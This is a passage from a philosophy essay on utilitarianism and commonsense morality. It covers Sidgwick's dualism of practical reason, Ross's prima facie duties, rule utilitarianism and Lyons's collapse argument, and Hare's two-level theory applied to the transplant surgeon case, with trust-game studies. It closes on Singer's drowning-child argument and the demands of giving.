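He also noticed that people turn to consequences when their rules conflict. Conservatives say it is unjust to upset expectations formed under existing laws, while reformers say the existing distribution of wealth is itself unjust. Since both sides appeal to justice, appealing to justice cannot settle the dispute, but a utilitarian can compare the harm of disappointing people with the benefit of the reform. Similarly, when people argue about what husbands and wives owe each other, each side predicts how its proposed rule would affect everyone's happiness.

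Scholars disagree about how much of Sidgwick's case for utilitarianism depends on this fit with common sense. Skelton (2010) reports in *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology* that Rawls thought the whole case did and read Sidgwick as using a form of reflective equilibrium, whereas Peter Singer thinks Sidgwick relied on self-evident principles.

The island promise is a hard case for Sidgwick's explanation. He held that breaking a promise is wrong because it disappoints expectations that the promiser chose to raise. The friend is dead and can no longer be disappointed, so on this view the survivor has almost no duty left. Many people would say the survivor still owes his friend something. Sidgwick could put that feeling down to training, but he would need evidence besides his own theory.

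### Why not keep the money?

Suppose the survivor is poor and could keep the fortune without anyone finding out. A utilitarian would tell him to give it to the hospital, and Ross would say he has no right to the money. Sidgwick agreed that keeping it would be wrong, but could not show that it would be irrational.

One principle that Sidgwick thought did pass his tests is benevolence, which requires each of us to regard anyone else's good as much as our own, except where it is smaller or harder to know or achieve. De Lazari-Radek and Singer have since defended this principle with an argument about evolution. But Sidgwick found it just as reasonable for a person to aim at his own greatest happiness. He argued that the difference between one person and another is real, and that each person is concerned with how his own life goes in a way that he is not concerned with anyone else's. He called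 the conflict between benevolence and self-interest the dualism of practical reason.

Acting morally usually benefits the person who does it. Sidgwick thought that selfish people miss many of life's best pleasures and that most of us would be happier with more sympathy for others. But morality can require someone to risk his life for strangers, and the happiness he gets from sympathy will not always make up for that risk. Sympathy may even give him a reason not to take it, since he feels most of it for his family, who would lose him if he died.

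A God who rewarded duty would remove the conflict between duty and self-interest, but Sidgwick could not find any moral intuition that such a God exists. Without one, he said, we need not abandon morality, but we must give up the idea of making it completely rational. When the two conflict, reason cannot settle the matter, and the stronger impulse determines what we do. Harrison says in *The sanctions of utilitarianism* that this problem made the first edition of Sidgwick's book a failure by his own account.

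The problem is no reason to prefer commonsense morality to utilitarianism, because a thorough egoist has no more reason to keep a promise that goes against their interests than to give to a hospital.

### Ross's answer

Ross thought a promise would bind us even if nobody else could ever be affected. In 1930, long before Smart described the island, Ross imagined two men dying alone together. One has made the other a promise that he can still keep. Breaking it could not reduce general confidence in promises, because nobody else will ever hear about it. Ross suspected that anyone who thought this cancelled the duty had not considered what a promise is.

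Ross's theory depends on what he called prima facie duties, each of which is a real moral reason that settles what we ought to do unless a weightier one opposes it. He listed duties to keep promises, make up for wrongs we have done, return kindnesses, distribute happiness according to merit, help others, improve ourselves and avoid harming people. When you miss an appointment with a friend to help accident victims, you do what you ought to, but the promise still counts. You should feel some regret about breaking it, and you may owe your friend something to make up for it.

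This explains Ross's verdict about the 1,001 units. Breaking the promise would do only one unit more good, which is too little to outweigh the duty to keep it. The same point makes Smart's island case less decisive than it first appears. If the hospital would save many lives, Ross could agree with Smart that it should have the money, but they would still disagree about whether the survivor had wronged his friend in some way and ought to regret it.

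Thomas Hurka (2014), in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, argues that Sidgwick's case against commonsense morality fails largely because he lacked Ross's idea that a rule can give you a reason to act without settling what you should do. Sidgwick thought that when two rules conflict, at least one must be wrong as it stands. But "you have a reason to keep your promise" and "you have a reason to help the injured" can both be true. They would contradict each other only if they were claims about what you should do all things considered. Brad Hooker (2000), in *Sidgwick and Common–Sense Morality*, also thinks that commonsense principles are more appealing as considerations to weigh than as final demands. On this reading, "keep your promises" needs no list of exceptions, because the accident victims give you a stronger reason without making the rule false.

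Hurka gives a good example against the claim that common sense is unconsciously utilitarian. Suppose you have harmed someone and can now either compensate her or give a stranger a benefit of the same size. If the duty to compensate were only a way of promoting happiness, it would not matter which you chose. Most people think the person you harmed comes first, even if the stranger would gain somewhat more. They would change their minds if you could save the stranger's life instead. So consequences matter to them, but Sidgwick often went further and inferred that nothing else did.

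He was also less strict with his own principles. He objected that we cannot weigh duties against each other precisely, although he admitted that we cannot weigh pleasures precisely either. To show that people agree about benevolence, he cited two philosophers, Samuel Clarke and Immanuel Kant. But Kant did not think we may lie or kill whenever it does the most good. Kant accepted benevolence as one duty among others, whereas under utilitarianism it must override all the rest.

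One of Sidgwick's objections still stands. If we simply see that promises bind us, we should also be able to see what counts as a promise and when it lapses, but often we can't. Ross replied that promises contain unspoken conditions that both people accept, but people can disagree about those too. Hurka grants that this is a serious problem, though he doubts that only commonsense rules face it. Sidgwick's utilitarian principle also leaves open whether to aim at the greatest total happiness or the greatest average.

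### Rule utilitarianism

A utilitarian can try to defend keeping the promise to the friend on the island by moving from act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its own results, to rule utilitarianism, which asks what rule would do the most good if everyone accepted it. Smart called the two theories "extreme" and "restricted". If everyone accepted that a survivor may break a deathbed promise when nobody will find out, such promises would comfort nobody. A rule of keeping them would do more good, so on this view the survivor should pay the jockey club.

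Smart thought this was irrational. Suppose following a rule gives the best results in 99% of cases, and we know this case is one of the other 1%. He asked why anyone who cares about human happiness should follow the rule anyway and allow avoidable misery. He called doing so "superstitious rule-worship". Mill had compared moral rules to the nautical almanac, the tables that save sailors from doing astronomy at sea. Smart imagined an almanac that was right only 99% of the time. A sailor who was sure of his own full calculation would be foolish to steer by the tables when they disagreed with it.

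Smart accepted that the sailor may have made a mistake, and that the tables could then be safer. A husband deciding whether to divorce, he said, will probably exaggerate his own unhappiness and underestimate the harm to his children, so he may do better to follow the conventional rule. This is a good reason for act utilitarians to respect rules, and Hare later built his two-level theory around it. But it gives the survivor on the island little reason to keep his promise to his friend, because he gains nothing from choosing the hospital.

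The American philosopher David Lyons raised a different problem in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965). He argued that some versions of rule utilitarianism require exactly the same acts as act utilitarianism.

1. Start with the rule "keep your promises", and find a kind of case in which breaking one does more good.
2. Add an exception for that kind of case. If everyone followed the new rule, the results would be better than if everyone followed the old one.
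3. Repeat this for every such case. The best rule now allows every breach that an act utilitarian would recommend.

A natural objection is that an act can be harmless when one person does it and disastrous when everyone does. In Smart's example, the government has banned people from watering their gardens during a drought, and one man secretly waters some flowers that he gives anonymously to a home for old ladies. The water he uses makes no difference, but the supply would fail if everybody did the same. Lyons answered that what other people are doing is part of the man's situation, so the relevant rule is "water your flowers only if so few others are doing it that no harm results". Everyone could follow that rule without emptying the reservoir, so the rule utilitarian has to permit what the act utilitarian permits.

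Smart had already given a shorter argument. Some rule utilitarians decided between two conflicting rules by looking directly at the consequences. But if "do whatever has the best results" is itself one of the rules, it conflicts with any other rule whenever breaking that other rule would do more good, so they would always end up deciding by consequences.

Hooker avoids the collapse by asking which rules would do the most good if nearly everyone had learned and accepted them, rather than if everyone followed them perfectly. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), he suggested counting 90% of each new generation as nearly everyone. A code with thousands of exceptions would be very hard to teach, and people would misapply it or bend it in their own favour. They would also know that others had accepted it, so a dying man would have little reason to trust a friend who believed in secret exceptions.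 The best code will therefore contain fairly simple rules, including one about promises and another that allows us to break the rest to prevent a disaster. This answers Lyons, because the simple rules will sometimes forbid an act that would have done more good.

Hooker answered the remaining objection, rule worship, by arguing that a rule consequentialist need not have an overriding aim of producing as much good as possible. She can therefore keep a promise when breaking it would do more good, without acting against her own aims. On his view, she accepts the theory because it fits our considered moral convictions better than its rivals do and gives them a single explanation.

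This clears her of inconsistency, but it would not persuade Smart, who thought that ordinary moral opinion was partly superstition and refused to treat it as evidence. Hooker's theory also competes with Ross's list of duties, which fits most of the same convictions. Ross does not have to explain our duty to keep our word to the dying man by what would happen if most people had learned a different rule.

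### Right only if nobody knows

Sidgwick addressed secrecy more directly than most later utilitarians. He thought that an act may be right to do, and to recommend in private, even if recommending it openly would be wrong. He also thought that an act may be right if done in perfect secrecy, even if recommending it to anyone would be wrong. If other people learned of the act, they might copy it where it does harm, or lose respect for a rule that they need.

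Sidgwick expected that secrecy would only rarely justify an act. He thought it was better for most people to believe that it never does, because disapproval can restrain only the acts that people hear about, and concealment encourages lying. In a community of enlightened utilitarians, he thought, these puzzles would disappear. In a book that went through seven editions, he suggested that until then "the doctrine that esoteric morality is expedient should itself be kept esoteric", meaning known only to a few.

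Bernard Williams called this view "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residences of British colonial governors. He pictured an elite who understand the real reasons for the moral rules and govern people who cannot question those reasons because nobody tells them what they are.

This is a powerful objection to utilitarians who want to run a society in secret, and history gives us little reason to trust people who think themselves wise enough to do so. It has less force against the survivor, who does not rule anyone. Smart did not want a utilitarian elite either. He thought utilitarians should spread their theory as widely as possible, because humanity was in more danger from the hydrogen bomb than from a rising divorce rate, and utilitarian thinking would improve international relations.

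In *Secrecy in consequentialism*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010) defend Sidgwick's view that consequentialism sometimes makes it right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly. They think this helps to explain how we can accept the theory while disapproving of some of its implications. For example, we may dislike what the survivor did, and a utilitarian will want us to, because people who didn't mind broken promises would soon break more of them.

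But this defence makes utilitarianism hard to test against our convictions. We would disapprove of breaking secret promises if it were wrong, but utilitarians would want us to disapprove even if it were right. Our disapproval therefore does little to help us decide between the two views, and utilitarians need some other argument for theirs.

Hooker's reply, *Publicity in morality* (2010), discusses the requirement that moral rules be suitable for everyone to know, teach to children and use to justify themselves to one another. De Lazari-Radek and Singer had attacked his theory for accepting it. The requirement can allow secret acts. Paying a proud friend's rent anonymously works only if the friend never finds out, but everyone could know and approve of a rule that allowed it. The survivor's rule does not meet the requirement, because a dying man who knew the rule would not have trusted him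 with the money.

Whether that counts against the survivor depends on what morality is for. If it is a set of rules by which people can justify themselves to each other, he has failed, because he could not have justified his rule to his friend. If the right act is simply the one with the best results, telling everyone which acts are right could itself do harm. Hooker's requirement will therefore seem obvious to people who hold the first view, but it gives people who hold the second no reason to change their minds.

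The economist Bryan Caplan makes a more practical complaint in *Singer and the Noble Lie*. A utilitarian who thinks people will reject her real views has a duty to hide them, so it is hard to know when to believe her. Caplan says that Singer has greatly reduced the amount he tells people to give to charity, to roughly 10% of their income, without explaining why. He suspects that Singer is understating what utilitarianism demands so as not to put people off. Singer is open about the general doctrine, though. In an interview excerpted in Caplan's *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, the podcaster Joe Walker asks about the paper, and Singer tells listeners to order the book he wrote with de Lazari-Radek, which has a chapter on the subject. But a utilitarian can say openly that concealment is sometimes right without telling us when she is concealing her own views.

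## The surgeon and the five patients: when to calculate and when to follow rules

A surgeon has five patients who will die today unless they get new organs. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each and the fifth needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type has come in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks him to donate his organs, and he sympathises but refuses. If she operates anyway, he will die and the five will live. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson described this case in "The Trolley Problem" (1985) and reported that everyone she asked said the surgeon may not operate.

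### Two cases against act utilitarianism

Act utilitarianism seems to imply that the surgeon should kill the young man, because one death is better than five. In Williams's example, Jim could at least say that the man he shot would have died anyway, whereas the young man will live if the surgeon leaves him alone.

Rosenqvist's *Hedonistic Act Utilitarianism* (2020) sets out the objection as a short argument. If utilitarianism is true, the surgeon is obliged to kill. She is not obliged to kill, so utilitarianism is false. The second premise is modest because it claims only that the surgeon may leave the young man alone.

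Thomson's story doesn't fully support the first premise. She stipulated that the transplants always work, but not that nobody will find out about the killing, or that other patients will keep coming to a clinic where they might be killed during a check-up. Rosenqvist's version supports the premise by stipulating that the killing produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain.

The British philosopher Philippa Foot had raised the same problem in a 1967 article. She asked why a driver may steer a runaway tram towards one man to avoid hitting five, when nobody may kill a man to save others with his organs. She also described a judge who can stop a riot only by having an innocent person executed.

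An older version of the judge's problem comes from H. J. McCloskey's "An Examination of Restricted Utilitarianism" (1957). A rape has stirred up hatred of the black people in a sheriff's district, and most people believe a particular black man did it. The sheriff knows he is innocent but can prevent riots by framing him. If he looks for the real culprit instead, the riots will probably kill some people and deepen the hatred, although he will do his best to control them. McCloskey thought an act utilitarian would have to frame the man.

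The sheriff would use the law to punish someone he knows is innocent, so the case adds injustice and deceit to the harm. Smart accepted in 1973 that a utilitarian might have to commit such an injustice, and said he hoped the circumstances would never arise.

### The archangel and the prole

R. M. Hare thought these objections rest on confusing two kinds of moral thinking, which he described in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the intuitive level, we apply principles we have learned, such as "don't kill the innocent", without asking what justifies them. At the critical level, we work out what to do, or which principles to adopt, by comparing the effects on everyone concerned and giving equal weight to equal preferences.

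Hare imagined two extreme characters to explain why people need both rules and calculation. The archangel has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought, and no human weaknesses such as a bias towards himself. In any new situation he can survey all the options and their consequences at once and choose the best, so he does not need rules. The prole, whose name comes from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, has these weaknesses to an extreme degree and cannot think critically at all, so he has to learn good principles from other people and stick to them. Each of us is a mixture of the two, in proportions that vary from person to person and from moment to moment.

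We use critical thinking to choose the rules. Someone with time to think and no personal stake asks what would happen if people generally accepted one set of principles or another. The principles must be simple enough to learn and to apply under pressure. They should suit the situations people will probably face, so common cases count for much more than ones that may never happen. The person choosing them must also allow for temptation. Archangels could safely follow a rule against killing "unless it does more good", but people would convince themselves that the exception covered whatever they wanted to do. The best principles are those that, if generally accepted, would bring people's conduct closest to the archangel's.

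Hare wanted strong feelings to go with these principles. A well-brought-up person is horrified by the thought of killing a patient and would feel terrible guilt if she did it. Without such feelings, she would probably give up the principle as soon as it became inconvenient.

This resembles rule utilitarianism, but Hare kept the act utilitarian's criterion. For Hare, the right act is the one an archangel would choose, and people follow rules because that gives them the best chance of acting as an archangel would.

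He thought that people should move to the critical level on three kinds of occasion:

- when two intuitive principles conflict, as when keeping an appointment means leaving an injured person by the road;
- when a case is so unusual that they have to ask whether the principles fit it;
- when they are choosing the principles themselves, for instance in deciding what to teach their children.

The surgeon seems to have two reasons to calculate, since her duty to save her patients conflicts with her duty not to kill, and her situation is very unusual. Hare discussed a similar case, in which two patients need organs and a homeless man whom nobody knows wanders into the hospital to get out of the cold. Hare thought that real doctors should not kill him, because they could not know enough about the consequences to be confident that it was for the best, and because good doctors would not seriously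 consider it.

### What the surgeon would have to know

Some invented numbers show how much she would need to know. Killing the young man to save five people is a net gain of four lives if all goes well. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody exposes her, and that the scandal would frighten enough people away from hospitals to cause 1,000 deaths. The expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives, so the expected result is 4 − 10 = −6, and she should not operate even with a 99% chance of getting away with it.

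If *p* is the chance of exposure, the expected result is 4 − 1,000*p*. This is zero when *p* is 0.004, or 1 in 250.

| Chance of exposure | Expected lives lost through lost trust | Expected net result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | −46 |
| 1% | 10 | −6 |
| 0.4% | 4 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 1 | +3 |
| 0% | 0 | +4 |

The turning point also depends on how many deaths we guess the lost trust would cause. If a scandal would cause only 100 deaths, the surgeon should operate whenever the chance of exposure is below 1 in 25. If it would cause 10,000, the chance has to be below 1 in 2,500.

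Nobody can estimate a risk that precisely while five people are dying in the next room, least of all someone who badly wants the number to be small. Suppose 100 surgeons in different hospitals each calculate that the chance of exposure is 0.1%, and all of them operate. Ninety-five are right, and each of their killings has an expected gain of 3 lives, or 285 in total. The other five have overlooked something, such as a nurse who keeps a diary, and their true risk is 20%. Each of their killings has an expected result of 4 − 200 = −196 lives, or −980 in total. The expected net loss across all 100 surgeons is 695 lives, compared with none if they had all followed a rule against killing patients. The surgeons cannot pick out the 95 good cases, as an archangel could, because they have all reached the same answer.

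This is a strong utilitarian argument for a firm rule in real hospitals. It fits the general view in *Utilitarianism and practical ethics* (MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell, 2023) that utilitarianism gives constraints no weight of their own but supports many ordinary prohibitions in practice.

But the argument's reason for the rule is odd. Rosenqvist points out that a theory can conflict with our intuitions about why an act is wrong as well as about whether it is wrong. Most people think the surgeon must leave the young man alone because of what she would be doing to him, and they would be surprised to hear that the main problem is people avoiding hospitals. Hare could reply that a good surgeon will think about the young man too, because that is how she should think at the intuitive level. Even so, on his theory her reason is not what ultimately makes the killing wrong.

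### If nobody will ever find out

A critic can stipulate that the operation is certain to succeed, that nobody will ever discover it, and that the surgeon will never kill again. The expected result is now a net gain of four lives, and the act utilitarian has to say that she should kill the young man.

Hare did not deny this, but he argued that our horror at it does not count against the theory. In his view, upbringing shapes our intuitions for situations we are likely to meet, and there is "no guarantee at all that they will be appropriate to unusual cases". Goodin says much the same about promises to dying friends on desert islands.

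Rosenqvist is a utilitarian, but he doubts that this reply works as it stands. Philosophers discuss such cases constantly, so if the trouble were lack of practice, they should have overcome it. Yet many of them still think the surgeon should not kill. The question of whether we may kill some people to help others is also familiar. And utilitarians who set aside unusual cases will lose some that support their view. Most people agree, for example, that a doctor who can treat either one patient or five should treat the five, but few of us will ever face that choice.

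His point about practice is the weakest of these. A doctor's intuitions improve because she finds out which patients recovered, but a philosopher who misjudges the transplant case never finds out that she was wrong. The point about familiarity is harder to answer. Hare needs to explain why perfect secrecy would make us worse at judging whether a surgeon may kill a healthy man for his organs.

### Judging the wrong case

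Rosenqvist prefers a different defence. He argues that people often try to imagine the case described, fail, and judge another one without noticing. Readers automatically fill in details that usually go with a scene, just as they imagine a dragon in a fantasy novel with scales. In a hospital, bodies can reject organs and people can reveal what happened. A reader who supplies these details is imagining a killing that does more harm than good, and a utilitarian agrees that such a killing is wrong.

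He illustrates this with a version in which all six patients die and the public stops trusting hospitals, but killing the patient still, by stipulation, produces the most pleasure minus pain. At first, he found himself imagining everything except that last stipulation. He thinks something similar happens, less obviously, in the ordinary case.

Rosenqvist therefore rewrites the story to make its stipulations easier to believe. Civilisation has collapsed, and Sarah, a doctor, runs an isolated desert hospital where robots perform transplants without ever botching one. She has six sedated patients, the last who will ever arrive, and can take any survivors to safety. She can kill the sixth to save the other five. Rosenqvist still finds the killing horrible, but he is weakly inclined to think that Sarah should do it. He admits that his utilitarian beliefs may have influenced him, and says it is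 enough for his argument if other people's opposition weakens.

He also describes a platform in empty space, in a universe that will end in ten minutes, where Sarah can give five people nine pleasant minutes by killing a sixth. This is a poor test. People might object less simply because the victim loses nine minutes, whereas the young man would lose perhaps fifty years. The desert hospital is a fairer test, because the sixth patient there has a life to go back to.

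Experiments support part of Rosenqvist's argument. In seven studies with 968 participants, Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues (2018), in *Certain Outcomes, Uncertain Intuitions*, found that people replaced the outcomes they were told to assume with their own estimates of what would probably happen, and that these estimates influenced their moral judgments. Shou and Song, in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, also found that participants did not treat stipulated outcomes as certain, and that their doubts correlated with their moral choices. But the moral judgments could also cause the doubts, since someone who thinks a killing is wrong may be quicker to doubt that it would work.

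Asking people whether they accept the story may not reveal the problem. Nautilus' *It's Time to Retire the Trolley Problem* describes a 2009 paper in which about 5% of participants in one study and 12% in another said they could not take the description seriously. If Rosenqvist is right, many of the others were also judging a different case without realising it.

However, doubts about the outcome probably do not explain the whole reaction. In six further studies, reported in *Ratio and Probability in Moral Judgment*, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2019) varied the number of lives at stake and the probabilities. They concluded that people respond to expected value but are still not consequentialists. Presumably, many people would object less to the surgeon's plan if they really believed it would work, but some would still object.

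### Can the surgeon believe in her own rule?

Bernard Williams developed a different objection to Hare in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). An honest person sees lying as something to avoid for its own sake, and seeing it this way is part of being honest. When she thinks at Hare's critical level, she has to regard her honesty as a device for producing good results. Williams thought that nobody could hold a disposition wholeheartedly while also regarding it this way, because the same person does both kinds of thinking and cannot forget the conclusions of one while doing the other.

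Hare answered that he did his own moral thinking in this way, so it must be possible. He was clearly right at least that someone can regard a rule as a device and still follow it firmly. A recovering alcoholic may know that one glass of champagne at his daughter's wedding would probably do no harm, and still refuse it without hesitation. His rule works because he does not reconsider it at every party.

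But the alcoholic does not believe that champagne is wrong in itself. Hare's surgeon is supposed to feel that killing the young man would be a terrible wrong to him, while believing on reflection that no kind of act is wrong apart from its results. She can be as firm as the alcoholic, but what she feels conflicts with her theory. Williams's objection therefore shows that utilitarians cannot fully believe what they are trained to feel when they learn their best rules, not that they will break those rules. A patient might reasonably want a surgeon who fully believes that the killing would wrong him.

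### Whom do people trust?

Psychologists have tested whether people prefer such a person. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, told American online workers how another person had answered a moral dilemma. Most of their studies then used a trust game. The participant gets a small sum, up to 30 cents in one version, and can send any part of it to the other person. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the other person decides how much to give back. Sending more is a sign of trust.

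The dilemmas included pushing a man off a footbridge and switching the trolley to a side track, the two trolley cases from the survey of philosophers. In another version of the footbridge case, a trapdoor drops the man onto the track. In the last dilemma, a trapped soldier begs his commander not to leave him for the enemy to torture to death, and the commander could kill him quickly instead.

| Dilemma | Participants | Share sent to a person who rejected the killing | Share sent to a person who approved it |
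|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, imaginary money | 219 | 63% | 40% |
| Footbridge, real money | 144 | 59% | 40% |
| Trapdoor | 101 | 67% | 56% |
| Switch | 122 | 53% | 59% |
| Trapped soldier | 145 | 51% | 64% |

Each difference was statistically significant except in the switch case. A larger study of 740 people again found more trust in those who refused to push, and no reliable difference in the switch case. In a follow-up to the soldier case, 454 participants learned either that the soldier wanted to die or that he did not. In both cases, they sent more money to people whose answers respected his wishes.

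In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) ran four more studies with 2,086 people. They added a case in which a researcher could find a vaccine by injecting lab assistants with substances that might kill them. They also tested impartiality, for example by asking whether a woman should give $500 to her grandson for car repairs or to a charity that vaccinates children against polio.

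In one study of 953 people, participants sent an average of 20.1 cents out of 30 to someone who rejected the sacrifice and 17.2 to someone who approved it. The gap came entirely from the vaccine case. The researchers suspected that the footbridge case showed no gap because online workers had seen it too often. In another study, participants played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if they cooperate. Participants cooperated with 73% of partners who had rejected the vaccine killing and 57% of those who had approved it.

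People who favoured strangers over family lost much less. Participants sent them as much money and cooperated with them as often, but expected them to make worse friends and spouses. In two of the four studies, participants thought they would make better political leaders, which fits Goodin's idea that impartiality suits officials better than spouses.

Replications have had mixed results. FORRT's replication database entry, *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, lists a successful one by Bostyn and Roets from 2017. But Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, got a different result when they varied the dilemma more widely. They analysed data from 930 people, each of whom played nine trust games, eight of them with partners whose answers they knew. Participants trusted people who shared their view, whether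 they accepted or rejected the sacrifice, and their own views mattered much more than the features of the dilemma. In a pilot study with 272 people, participants even preferred the utilitarian when the question was whether to flood a small town to save a larger one.

In 2016, by contrast, participants who would have pushed the man showed no consistent preference for people who agreed with them. The safest conclusion is that someone who would kill an unwilling person to save others loses the trust of people who would not, who are the majority in cases like the footbridge.

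In a conversation that appears in Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman said that if he is a consequentialist, you cannot fully trust him, because "under some circumstances, I might decide to break the rule" while dealing with you. A patient has the same worry about a surgeon who thinks killing her would be right if it saved enough other people.

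This strengthens Hare's case for firm rules. The calculation above counted the harm only if somebody exposed a killing, but patients may also stay away from a surgeon who has never killed anyone if they think she would. She therefore does some good by being known as someone who would not consider killing a patient.

The experiments do not support a blanket ban on killing, though. Participants trusted people who would kill the soldier at his own request, and they did not penalise people who would turn the trolley. A utilitarian who chose rules for the sake of trust would do better to choose a rule against using people without their consent, which would protect the young man.

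The experiments also don't show that people who give utilitarian answers deserve less trust. In the 2018 prisoner's dilemma, participants who approved of the utilitarian option cooperated 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the rest, although the gap was not significant in a fuller analysis. If the distrust is mistaken, utilitarians could try to correct it, but until they succeed, frightened patients will still avoid hospitals. We also can't infer from games played for a few cents whether a scandal would cause 1,000 deaths or ten.

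All these benefits depend on what other people know or suspect. If the critic stipulates that nobody will ever learn what the surgeon did or what kind of person she is, the expected result returns to +4.

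## The child in the pond: how much must we give?

Peter Singer, an Australian utilitarian, used a simple case to argue that commonsense morality asks too little. You are walking past a shallow pond and see a child drowning. You can wade in and pull her out, but you will get your clothes muddy. Almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to walk on. Singer (1972) argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* that it is just as wrong for people in rich countries to buy things they don't need while others die for lack of food or medicine.

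Peter Singer was writing in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had left at least nine million refugees from East Bengal destitute. Britain had given £14.75 million, more than most countries, and had already spent over £275 million on developing Concorde.

### The argument in steps

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
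3. By giving money to relief organisations, we can prevent such suffering and death without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.
4. So we ought to give, and it is wrong not to.

Singer believed this strong version of the second premise. He also offered a weaker one, which requires us to prevent something very bad only if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. He thought hardly anyone could deny the weaker version, and that following it would still transform how people in rich countries live.

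You can accept these premises without believing that only well-being matters or that we should maximise the total. The first is common ground and the third is a factual claim. Singer's second premise counts doing something "wrong in itself" as a sacrifice, so a person who accepts constraints can agree with it and still refuse to cut up the young man in the surgery. The premise is utilitarian mainly in its impartiality. Under the strong version, your own interests get no extra weight for being yours, which removes most of the options that commonsense morality allows. The weak version lets readers decide for themselves what is morally significant. Singer said in a later postscript that he had wanted to persuade non-utilitarians too, and he quoted Thomas Aquinas in the article itself, who held that whatever a man has in superabundance belongs by natural right to the poor.

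The philosopher John Arthur pointed out a loophole in the weak version. Someone could sincerely think that being well dressed matters morally, and would then owe very little. Singer conceded this and fell back on the strong version.

### What it asks of someone on $60,000

Suppose Anna lives alone and takes home $60,000 a year. *Our Top Charities*, by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, puts the average cost of saving a life at between $3,500 for vitamin A supplements and $5,500 for mosquito nets. A net costs only about $6, but most of the children who sleep under one would have survived without it.

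Say that Anna spends $6,000 a year on things she herself thinks have no moral significance, such as clothes she hardly wears. Say also that she could live on $20,000 without damaging her health or losing her job. At $5,500 a life:

| Version | Anna gives each year | Anna keeps | Lives saved each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | $6,000 | $54,000 | about 1 |
| Strong | $40,000 | $20,000 | about 7 |

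Even the weak version would require her to save more than forty people over a forty-year career. The strong version may require her to give more than $20,000. Singer said that it seems to require giving until another gift would cause the giver as much suffering as it relieved, which would leave her living much like a refugee. She could keep whatever she needs to keep earning, because she would give less if she collapsed from overwork.

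These prices are rough. GiveWell (2021) says its estimates are often highly uncertain, and that an extra donation may achieve less than the average one because the best opportunities get money first. Even if the true cost were three times as high, Anna would still save a child about every three years under the weak version and two a year under the strong one.

### Is the distant child different?

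Singer thought distance had once been a fair excuse, because people could not easily know what was needed far away or get help there. Frances Kamm, an American philosopher, objected that the pond and famine relief differ in too many ways to show whether distance itself matters. She compared two cases that differ only in distance. In the first, you are visiting a foreign country and many children are drowning in a pond beside you. You alone can save one, by putting $500 into a machine that will scoop him out. In the second, the pond is in a distant part of the country. Kamm thought you have a stronger duty to the near child.

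She may be right, and many people share her reaction. But a weaker duty can still be strong. I doubt many people would say the visitor may keep the $500 for a new coat just because the pond was a hundred miles away.

A second difference is that millions of other people could help the distant child. Singer thought it obvious that other people standing around doing nothing would not excuse you for leaving the child in the pond. He also considered a better argument. If everyone in my position gave £5, the refugees would have enough, and I have no reason to give more than anyone else, so I only need to give £5. Singer replied that this conclusion doesn't follow, because not everyone in my position actually gives £5.

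The pond is also an emergency, whereas poverty is chronic. Sterri and Moen defended this distinction in *The ethics of emergencies* (2021) by comparing the duty to rescue to informal insurance. Emergencies are rare and could happen to any of us, so we all gain from a rule that whoever is nearby must help. Chronic poverty is different, because Anna will never need a villager in Chad to rescue her. The comparison explains well why the norm exists, but it doesn't seem to explain why the rescue is a duty. If the drowning child's parents were tourists flying home that evening who could never return the favour, you would still have to pull her out.

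I think the last difference matters most. You will probably come across at most one drowning child in your life, but GiveWell (2026) cites figures showing 4.33 million children under five died in poorer countries in 2024, or about one every seven seconds. Travis Timmerman (2015) devised a pond case in which children also keep needing rescue. Hackers are draining Lisa's bank account, $200 at a time, and she can stop them only by going to the bank in person. On the way she comes across one drowning child after another, and each rescue costs her another $200. Timmerman thought Lisa need not spend her whole life rescuing children and may at some point go to the bank.

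If so, repeating the argument about one pond is not enough to establish a duty to give away almost everything. But Lisa still has to save some of the children, probably a good many. Someone who has never given anything is like a Lisa who saved none of them.

### Unger's car and envelope

The American philosopher Peter Unger argued in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996) that our different reactions to near and distant need are a mistake. In one of his cases, you are driving a vintage car you have restored when you meet a man on a country road who has badly cut his leg while trespassing. He will lose the leg unless you drive him to hospital, but you drive away because his blood would ruin your leather seats, which would cost over $5,000 to repair. In another case, you throw away a letter from UNICEF asking for $100, which would keep more than thirty children from dying soon.

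Most people think that driving away is very wrong and that ignoring the letter is not. Yet helping the man would have cost the driver fifty times as much and saved one leg rather than thirty lives, and the man was partly to blame for his injury. Unger examined the other differences between the cases and concluded that none of them could justify judging the two so differently. He thought we excuse ourselves for ignoring the letter because the children's need is not conspicuous to us, and because they belong to such a vast group that helping a few feels futile.

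The price in the letter now looks far too low. On GiveWell's figures, $100 would cover about a fiftieth of the cost of saving a life. But the comparison still holds, because the money needed to repair the car seats would save roughly one child, and a child's life matters more than a man's leg.

Unger inferred that our reactions to particular cases often fail to express our basic moral values. As further evidence, he described a case in which a runaway trolley will kill six people. You can divert it towards three others, stop it by a collision that kills two, or stop it by sending a heavy man on roller skates into its path, which kills only him. Unger reported that people who see all the options tend to accept using the skater, although they reject it when the only alternative is to do nothing. He argued that if irrelevant options can change our verdicts, we should not trust those verdicts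 much. He concluded that we ought to give away most of what we have, and may even steal from others if saving lives requires it.

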